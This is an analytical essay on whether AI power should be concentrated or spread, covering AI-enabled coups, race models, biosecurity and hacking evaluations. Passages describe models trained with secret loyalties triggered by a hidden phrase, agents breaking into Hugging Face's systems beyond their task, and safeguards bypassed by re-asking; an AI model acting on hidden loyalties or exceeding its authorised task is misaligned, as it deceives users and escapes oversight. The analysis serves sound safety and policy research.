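One danger is that leaders could fill their institutions with AI systems loyal to them personally. Today a president who orders the arrest of the opposition relies on a chain of people who can refuse, delay or call a journalist. AI systems that obeyed the president personally would do none of these things. More developers would not help much, because the president could buy from several and demand obedience from each, unless some refused to comply and the government couldn't manage without them. Wider public access to AI might help citizens organise, but would not let them countermand an order to a drone. It would be more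 useful to design official systems to refuse plainly illegal orders, and to divide the power to change those systems among several offices.

Someone at an AI developer could also train a model with a hidden loyalty, so that it secretly served one person while appearing to be an ordinary product. Government agencies might install it without knowing about the loyalty, and if the developer used it to help build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to those models.

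Having more developers would increase the chance that at least one produces a compromised model. If each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, for example, the chance that at least one of ten would is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. But the plotters would then control only some of the systems in use, and investigators could use rival models to check the suspect one. A government benefits from this only if it divides its critical work among several suppliers. Wider access to models, particularly to their weights, would let more outsiders look for hidden loyalties. They might still miss a loyalty that appears only in response to a secret phrase, because nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its weights.

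The last route is exclusive access to a decisive capability. A few executives or officials might have sole use of a model far better than any other at hacking, weapons design or military planning, perhaps for months before the public knew it existed. Having more developers would help more against this route than against the others if they were close behind the leader, because a rival with a similar model could build defences. Wider access would also help, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which may be too long, and releasing a powerful hacking tool publicly would also give it to criminals. Davidson and his co-authors favour sharing such capabilities among several independent bodies, which would end the monopoly without a public release.

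### What unmatched power does to its holders

People who gained this much power might have good intentions at first, but one essay, which its author calls deliberately one-sided, gives a reason to expect those intentions to decay. Few people would trust a random person with absolute power, yet society mostly works because, the essay argues, people with roughly similar power depend on one another. Staff leave a manager who lies to them, and politicians who ignore critics lose votes. A group whose AI far surpassed everyone else's could ignore these pressures, and it would attract people who wanted power for its own sake. The author accepts that a single dominant project might still be the best option available, because many separate projects could find it harder to agree on safety standards.

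King Leopold II is a difficult case for the view that rulers behave worst when they fear rivals, and so might become kinder if nobody could threaten them. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch, and parliament limited his power. In the Congo Free State, which he controlled personally, his agents enforced rubber quotas with killing and mutilation. His unchecked power there helps explain the difference, as do racism and the profits from rubber. A ruler with advanced AI would not need forced labour, but would not need the population for anything else either, and so might have less reason to treat people well.

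A kind ruler also has to hand over power eventually. Drago and Laine point out that if one actor controls everything and a later transfer of power goes wrong, nobody else can put it right. A follower of Pettit would find the arrangement unacceptable even under the kind ruler, because everyone's freedom depends on one party's goodwill.

### Norway and the limits of law

Strong institutions can make whoever controls a central resource serve the public. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen, and ordinary Norwegians have benefited from it. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had honest, capable officials. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. If AI follows the same pattern,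 a country needs sound institutions before the technology arrives.

But Norway has never faced the situation Ball fears. About 70% of its public revenue comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on people's earnings and spending, and its police and army are staffed by people. When a Norwegian court rules against the government, officials carry out the ruling. If AI systems did the officials' work and obeyed the head of government, he or she could stop the ruling from being carried out.

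Ball took his title from James Madison, who helped write the United States Constitution and doubted that "parchment barriers", or written limits on power, would hold on their own. Madison and his colleagues tried to set rival powers against one another. Ball wants a similar balance for AI, so that no actor or small group can dominate the rest. Such a balance falls well short of complete decentralisation. He compares the American design to the solar system, in which moons circle planets and planets circle a central sun. In his view, a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be badly balanced.

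### Are governments more dangerous than companies?

The loss of leverage is even more worrying with states than with technology companies, because states already have armies, police and the power to tax. Mises Wire's *Magnifica Humanitas, AI, and the State*, a libertarian opinion piece, criticises Leo XIV for warning about surveillance by private platforms without mentioning that states could build it too. The piece argues that regulators are as fallible and corruptible as anyone else, so central regulation moves concentrated power to the state and makes it legal and permanent.

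This is a serious objection to any plan that simply transfers control of AI from companies to a ministry, because the ministry would gain a powerful technology on top of its existing power to coerce. It is a weaker objection to regulation in general, since laws can also limit what governments do with AI and stop a company from cutting off its rivals.

*Mises Wire* also blames monopoly largely on the state, arguing that central banks steer capital towards big firms. But economies of scale in AI would favour concentration even without central banks. The piece presents subsidiarity as a principle for dispersing power and leaves out the duty it places on higher bodies to help when lower ones cannot cope. A town that depended on one AI supplier would still depend on it if the state withdrew.

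### Is central control unavoidable?

In his personal essay *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees that AI technology requires concentrated control, a belief that leads some people to accept it. Barak, who works on AI safety and has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, accepts that developers make AI more intelligent by using more data, computing hardware and electricity. In the 1970s, hobbyists in California hoped that small, cheap machines would free people from the big computers of companies like IBM, and the personal computer partly fulfilled that hope. AI is instead moving towards ever larger data centres.

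Barak worries that power will concentrate by default, but he denies that the size of the machines determines who governs them. Legislators, institutions and the public can decide how much efficiency or safety to give up for individual autonomy. A data centre that only a giant company can afford to build could still serve many independent customers, under rules the company did not write.

Barak applies the same reasoning to a benevolent AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems aligned with human values might one day decide how to share out resources among people. Barak thinks this looks like a benevolent dictator. He believes no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that a model's good character cannot substitute for democratic decisions.

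Others argue that AI is too dangerous for anyone but a government or a careful laboratory to control. Barak agrees that the risks are real but points out that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in the United States during Senator McCarthy's anti-communist campaign, and the American surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed was partly directed at real terrorists. Barak believes the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case. He recommends investing in safeguards while testing how large the risks are and how well the safeguards work.

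These examples are a good reason to distrust open-ended emergency powers, but they are less helpful in judging a danger that might kill millions before anybody could learn from it. Barak also does not say which institutions would keep power divided as leading models become more expensive. He shows that central control is a choice, but the alternatives may be expensive, and a country that chose one would have to keep paying for it.

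### When the owner is not in control

The warnings about coups and dictators mostly assume that an AI's owner controls it, which may be false. Ball cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. He takes it to show that agents can go beyond their assigned tasks and build on one another's discoveries in ways nobody authorised. A far more capable AI with its own aims could be a greater danger than any human owner, and its builder's intentions would make little difference.

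*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a misaligned AI that acts on its own and a person who misuses an obedient AI as separate dangers. A developer could remove the first danger by making its models perfectly obedient, yet leave an aspiring dictator with a more dependable tool. The paper also cautions that people do not permanently lose power just by delegating work to machines. They may still have the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, a hospital that lets AI schedule its operations has lost little power if its staff can soon take the work back.

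The dangers of a coup and of misaligned AI can also make each other worse. A plotter who replaces guards and officials with AI removes the people who might have noticed the AI misbehaving, and has to trust it to carry out the coup. Requiring several people to approve an AI's most consequential actions could therefore protect against both dangers. Adding more developers is less clearly helpful, because each new one could produce a misaligned system.

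### Cheap AI and the price of labour

Drago and Laine want to put AI in the hands of ordinary people, first as tools that make them more productive and later as systems aligned to individual users. They hope people will then keep their economic value, and therefore their bargaining power. Their own account of the labour market casts doubt on this. They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. A manager who likes the staff might want to keep them, but a competitor that switched to AI could undercut the firm.

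More competition among AI developers would speed this up. Suppose the employee costs $50,000 a year. A monopolist might charge $45,000 for the AI, and many firms would not bother to switch. Ten rival developers would push the price towards the AI's running cost, say $10,000, and the employee would have to accept roughly that much to keep the job. Competition protects firms from being overcharged, but it also lowers what they will pay people for work that AI can do. It may also push people out of decision-making.

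Universal access does not solve the problem either. If everyone has the same AI accountant, nobody can earn a living by selling its services. Income goes instead to the owners of things that remain scarce, such as land, energy and computing hardware. Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045. He considers this somewhat low because he hopes technology will keep complementing human work for a time, but he admits that some would find it alarmingly high.

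People could still live well without wages if they owned shares in the automated economy or if governments taxed its owners. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would be so generous. They cite a history of inequality, *The Great Leveler*, which attributes every past large reduction in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemic. They also argue that even if parents insist on human teachers, the state will have no financial incentive to pay for schools.

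This seems too pessimistic about democracies. Retired people produce little that a government can tax, yet they win generous pensions and medical care because they vote. A large population without jobs might do the same, as long as elections still decided who held power. Spreading AI tools would do little to keep elections decisive, and far less than preventing any leader from gaining sole command of the machines that enforce the law.

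### How experts rank the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

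A panel of experts gave power centralisation an average severity of 3.47 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among the five levels of harm over the next five years. For example, an expert who gave the levels 6, 12, 29, 35 and 18 points, in that order, would produce a score of 3.47. Power centralisation ranked fourth, but the three risks above it all scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little.

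| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Estimated chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These estimates apply if governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate for power centralisation fell from 18% to 11%. In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation came second, with 23.5% choosing it, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

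The 18% covers more than the risk of an AI dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues' full name for the category is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so an expert who expected growing inequality but no loss of democracy could still rate it highly. Irreversible global authoritarian rule would meet the threshold for catastrophe, but so would more than a million deaths, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion even if nobody died.

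The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, 12.1% to 24.8%, reflects variation among the experts' answers, not how often such judgments prove right. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People who study a risk may be unusually worried by it, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Power centralisation was among the risks the experts disagreed about more, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence data collection or analysis.

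The survey supports treating concentrated power as a major risk, but it did not cover whether spreading control would reduce that risk. The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks in general to governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, and to the developers of general-purpose models. These organisations are also the most likely to hold concentrated power.

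## What is the danger of giving everyone powerful AI?

Giving powerful AI to everyone would make it harder for a few people to dominate the rest, but it would also equip the small number who want to cause mass harm. The usual fears are that a handful of people could engineer a pathogen or disable the computers that run hospitals and power grids. The danger depends on how much AI helps such people and whether everyone else can defend themselves in time.

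### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls more through luck than through careful policy.

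Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. If household materials had been enough, a government could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. A ban on glass would not have removed the glass people already had. Bostrom expects that hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, some out of hatred or delusion, some for ransom, and some just to see what would happen.

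Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

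A weapon can be dangerous because it is very easy to make or because a single use does enormous damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years if the same five people could spend that year making a germ that killed billions after a single release. He guesses that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a new weapon might need anywhere from one to hundreds of willing users to devastate civilisation.

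Limiting a technology to a few actors does not remove every danger on Bostrom's list. Some inventions could give a powerful state an incentive to strike first, and two frightened superpowers would then be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom argues that only much stronger policing and global governance could protect the world against every kind of black ball. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software would watch the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he deliberately leaves the drawbacks of surveillance for others to weigh. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that such technologies may exist but denies that worldwide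 state surveillance would help. One reason to agree is that the system would give whoever ran it the most complete tool of repression ever built, and might also radicalise some of the people it watched.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Bostrom's reasoning relies on large numbers, and the calculation used earlier for compromised AI developers shows why they matter. Suppose that each of n actors has a probability p of causing a disaster, independently of the others. Each has a probability 1 − p of not causing one, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

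chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table sets p at 0.1% and also includes a single controller who abuses power with a probability q of 10%. All these numbers are invented.

| Who has the technology | Share of attempts that defences stop | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 actors | None | 0.5% |
| 1,000 actors | None | 63% |
| 1,000 actors | 99% | 1% |
| 1 million actors | 99% | Over 99.9% |
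| 1 controller | None | 10% |

With these numbers, the controller is much safer than 1,000 actors whom nobody can stop, but ten times as dangerous as 1,000 actors facing strong defences. The risks are equal when defences stop about nine in ten attempts. If a million people have the technology, defences have to stop 99.99% of attempts for the risk to be as low as the controller's. This is a problem for open release, because nobody can limit how many people download a file.

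The result also depends on treating all disasters as equally bad. A society can recover from an attack that kills a thousand people, but perhaps not from a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. An engineered pandemic could be worse than either. A controller might also become more or less trustworthy over time, so even a well-founded estimate of q might not hold for long.

The assumption of independence is especially doubtful because the actors all face the same uncertainty about how hard the weapon is to make. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is fairly easy, in which case p is 1% for everyone, and a 90% chance that it is impossible, in which case p is zero. The average p is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one disaster among 1,000 actors falls from 63% to about 10%. If the weapon is easy to make, however, the expected number of disasters is about ten. Imitation would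 also lead to clusters of attacks. Bostrom points out that after one attack everyone would know that such a thing was possible. Copycats would not change the chance of a first disaster, but they would add to the total.

The formula also leaves out the good that other actors do. If most of the 1,000 use the technology to detect attacks and develop treatments, each new actor may lower p for all the others. People who favour open release mostly rely on this effect.

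### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep copies, share them and run them without being monitored. They can also remove the developer's safeguards. A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability in the model can only warn people.

Open weights also have advantages. The health service would gain control over its data and model versions. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights.

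Structured access is meant to keep some of these benefits without the loss of control. Shevlane (2022) notes in *Structured Access* that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. Some laboratories already do this with DNA, screening customers' orders and printing the sequences for them without handing over the printer.

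Publishing only part of a model works badly. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the model until they found a substitute for that code online, and then they had full use of it. Shevlane concludes that any amount of information that is enough for the good uses of such a technology is also enough for the bad ones.

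An operator that runs the model on its own machines can make finer distinctions between uses. With GPT-3, an early language model, OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could monitor customers' use, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later. Shevlane adds that an operator can let customers adapt a model, or let outside scientists test its inner workings, without handing over the weights.

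Attackers can get past these controls. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. An operator that notices an attack can at least close the account and fix the weakness for all its users. But someone may also steal the model's weights, and the operator's controls don't work on a stolen copy.

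### What AI adds in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are the most frightening possible misuse, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without a teacher and had to choose their own materials from a stock list. The virus they tried to produce is not known to cause disease.

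Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five people without AI (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI came closest to making a clear difference in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences for assembling genetic material, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

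The trial does not show that AI is useless to beginners. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

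A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and buy materials, both of which the researchers provided. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks and use newer models than those of mid-2025. The participants' models lacked the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology questions, so the trial measured how much the models could help without those filters. An industry body for leading AI developers helped fund the trial and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

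AI helped far more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than with a beginner's help. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to dangerous uses, despite the services' safeguards.

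These results are consistent if AI supplies knowledge much more easily than practical skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering questions about laboratory problems, but a beginner who reads the answer still has to keep the cells alive. This barrier may weaken as models get better at interpreting photographs and people get better at using the models, or as machines take over more of the laboratory work. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might gain more from the knowledge.

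### Hacking with open models

Computer attacks require no laboratory, so a capable model can do more of the work itself. In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could manage to ones that usually require an expert with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

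AISI also tested the models on attacks that need long planning. In one, a model must break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines by completing 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released about seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap was six to ten months, so open models appear to be catching up in this field.

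The attacks were also cheap. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks, but AISI got round this by asking again.

The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended bank. AISI also made only a light effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so their true ability is probably somewhat higher than the test results suggest.

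The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), which Bengio chairs, is a broader review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. It describes an AI agent that placed in the top 5% of teams in a major hacking competition in 2025. Criminals can also buy ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill needed for an attack, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

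The review's findings on biology are less certain. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the review found that AI can produce laboratory instructions and help solve problems with experiments, but that practical barriers make the increase in real danger very uncertain. Its findings on open-weight models are clearer. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reports that the review found their misuse harder to prevent and trace.

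### Holding back the most dangerous capabilities

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full hacking abilities.

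A restricted release gives selected defenders a chance to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool. It is a strong form of structured access, since the operator decides both who may use a dangerous ability and how. But organisations outside the selected group benefit only if the group's repairs reach the software they use. A small hospital with outdated computers may be the easiest to attack, but it is unlikely to be among the first testers.

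The head start may also be short. In June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leaders. He warned that they could soon match Mythos, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). A later test suggests that Mythos is harder to catch up with than older models were. AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was the best open-weight model yet at hacking but still far behind the leading American ones. It also helped with attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

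### How much risk does an open model add?

Many defenders of open models say that these comparisons address the wrong question. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that analysts should assess marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and closed models. They say analysts should also consider existing defences and how easily people could strengthen them. Most of the earlier research on misuse that they examined was not enough to answer these questions.

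The trial by Hong and colleagues partly addresses this criticism by comparing AI with the internet alone. In the invented example with 1,000 actors and no defences, multiplying p by their estimate of 1.4 would raise the chance of a disaster from 63% to 75%, so most of the danger would have existed without AI. The marginal risk of open weights is smaller still if an attacker could get nearly the same help from a closed model, as the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study seem to have done.

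Comparing the risk of each new model only with that of the last can mislead. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6, yet each might look harmless on its own. A small increase also matters more as more people gain access. Comparisons are therefore most useful against a fixed baseline, such as what a determined person could do before any of the models existed.

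### Strengthening defences instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that societies should rely more on resilience than on restricting models. A request often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is harmful. Someone who asks a model for a persuasive email might use it to sell shoes or steal passwords. An email filter that catches the fraud works whichever model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting AI to a few organisations would create single points of failure, where one theft or bad decision could defeat the whole system.

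The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports this view. It calls for stronger infrastructure, better tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. It also warns that restricting harmful hacking abilities can slow defenders, who need the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do.

Resilience works better against some attacks than others. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines, although many owners will be slow to install it. But a vaccine takes months to develop, test and distribute even when everything goes well, and a fast-spreading germ could kill a great many people before it was ready. The case for restricting a capability is therefore much stronger in biology than in everyday fraud.

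Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, offers a compromise in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She expects dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, because building a model with any given ability gets steadily cheaper. But these capabilities appear first in a few expensive models, so society has time to prepare before they spread. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. On this view, restriction is worthwhile only if people use the time it gains to prepare.

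In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) explains why the interval cannot last. Governments can monitor the huge data centres that train the largest models, but small models may soon match what large ones do now. He cites one projection that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, so training that costs $100 million today would then cost $100,000. A rule that covers only very expensive training would therefore miss a growing number of capable models, though Kembery cautions that progress in shrinking models may hit a limit.

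AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Four to seven months may be enough to repair widely used software, but it is not enough to replace old control systems in a power grid. Governments could start slow work like this now, before anyone demonstrates the capability that makes it urgent.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to give defenders an advantage over attackers. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he recommends speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of disease outbreaks, and software whose security can be proved mathematically. Bostrom also wants protective technology to arrive before dangerous technology. They differ mainly over what to do if defence never catches up. Bostrom thinks attackers may always have the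 advantage with some weapons, in which case faster work on defences would only delay the danger. Buterin regards a central authority powerful enough to stop every attack as itself a grave danger, and he would accept more uncertainty to avoid it.

### Who appointed the gatekeepers?

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues that restricting AI models could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. He was responding to a proposal that governments set safety standards for the most advanced models and perhaps license their developers. He reasons that no one can make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse, any more than a pen or a computer. A rule that demands guaranteed safety would therefore allow the public only a narrow service, while the developer's staff keep the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful,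 he argues, these insiders will gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them.

Howard expects this advantage to attract the wrong people. Criminals and foreign governments would try to steal the weights, and ambitious people would seek jobs that gave them access. A licensing board would also be a target, since it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world. In the formula, q would rise as the controller's position became more valuable, and a successful theft would leave more than one controller.

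He recommends regulating how people use AI instead of how they develop it. Anyone who does harm with a model should be liable, and anyone who connects AI to sensitive equipment should have to disclose it and undergo checks. For example, if criminals could misuse DNA printers, governments should secure the printers, which would be far less intrusive than controlling every computer. Because most people are not malicious, he also thinks society would be safer if experts everywhere had full access to the best models and could study the threats.

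Securing the printers is a good idea whatever governments decide about models. Liability is less reliable, because it does not deter someone willing to die in the attack, and no court can compensate the victims of a pandemic. Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because models do nothing until someone uses them. But developers use models to test them, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during such a test. Some of his predictions depended on 2023 costs, when he thought that $100 million would be enough to train a leading model and that many large companies could afford one. Rules on development now affect far fewer organisations, but those organisations have more power over everyone else.

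The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), puts the cost in the billions. He accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, and he does not want openness regardless of the risk. But he objects that a few private companies are deciding who may do advanced research and which kinds, although nobody gave them that authority. He cites an Anthropic policy that could quietly make its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski believes the company's real mistake was assuming the decision was its to make.

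To answer this kind of objection, Shevlane relies, like Seger and colleagues, on the difference between access and governance. Publishing a model gives users freedom over their own copies, but no power over what anyone else does. He also doubts that wider access would make society more equal. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but only the police can use them to arrest people, and an employee who downloads surveillance software cannot install it on the boss's computer. He proposes instead that governments or independent bodies set rules for operators, much as governments ban shops from selling alcohol to children.

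Konwinski wants a research commons, a shared institution with enough computing power and money, from public and private sources, for independent scientists to work close to the frontier. More of them could then look for dangers and challenge AI companies' claims about safety, as researchers do in medicine and aviation. He concedes that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest developers, but hopes that scarcity will lead its scientists to methods those developers have overlooked. But the commons would need a rule for what to do if its scientists built a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Whoever had the power to withhold the model's weights would be a gatekeeper too, although the public might have some say in who that was.

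## Is one AI developer safer than many?

Controls on a finished model do not address the race to build the next one. Developers who fear being overtaken have a reason to cut short their safety work. Merging them into one project would remove that reason, but the project would hold the kind of unmatched power that critics of centralisation fear. Which danger is greater depends partly on how much competition erodes safety, and a simple mathematical model helps to show when that erosion would occur.

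### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

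Each of n teams has a capability set at random between 0 and µ, so a high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. Its loss is the added risk of ruining a race it would have won anyway. It wins one race in n, so that loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting their precautions until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at:

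s = µ/(en)

With n teams, the chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. When µ and e both equal 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. In a crowded race, a team will probably lose whatever it does, so it has less to fear from its own recklessness, but cutting corners helps it as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two cases. In the first, cutting corners helps a lot and the teams are bitter rivals. In the second, skill matters more and the rivalry is milder.

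| What the teams know | 2 teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | 5 teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | 2 teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) | 5 teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because it lets a team work out when gambling would benefit it. If capabilities are public, the leader knows how far ahead it is. The runner-up can overtake by setting its safety level below the leader's by more than that lead. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.3 without giving the runner-up a reason to take the bigger gamble. The chance of disaster in such a race is 70%.

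Extra teams reduce the risk in one part of the table, where skill matters and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks there, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Today's developers publish their test scores and sell their models openly, so they are probably closer to the bottom row, where extra teams increase the risk in both cases.

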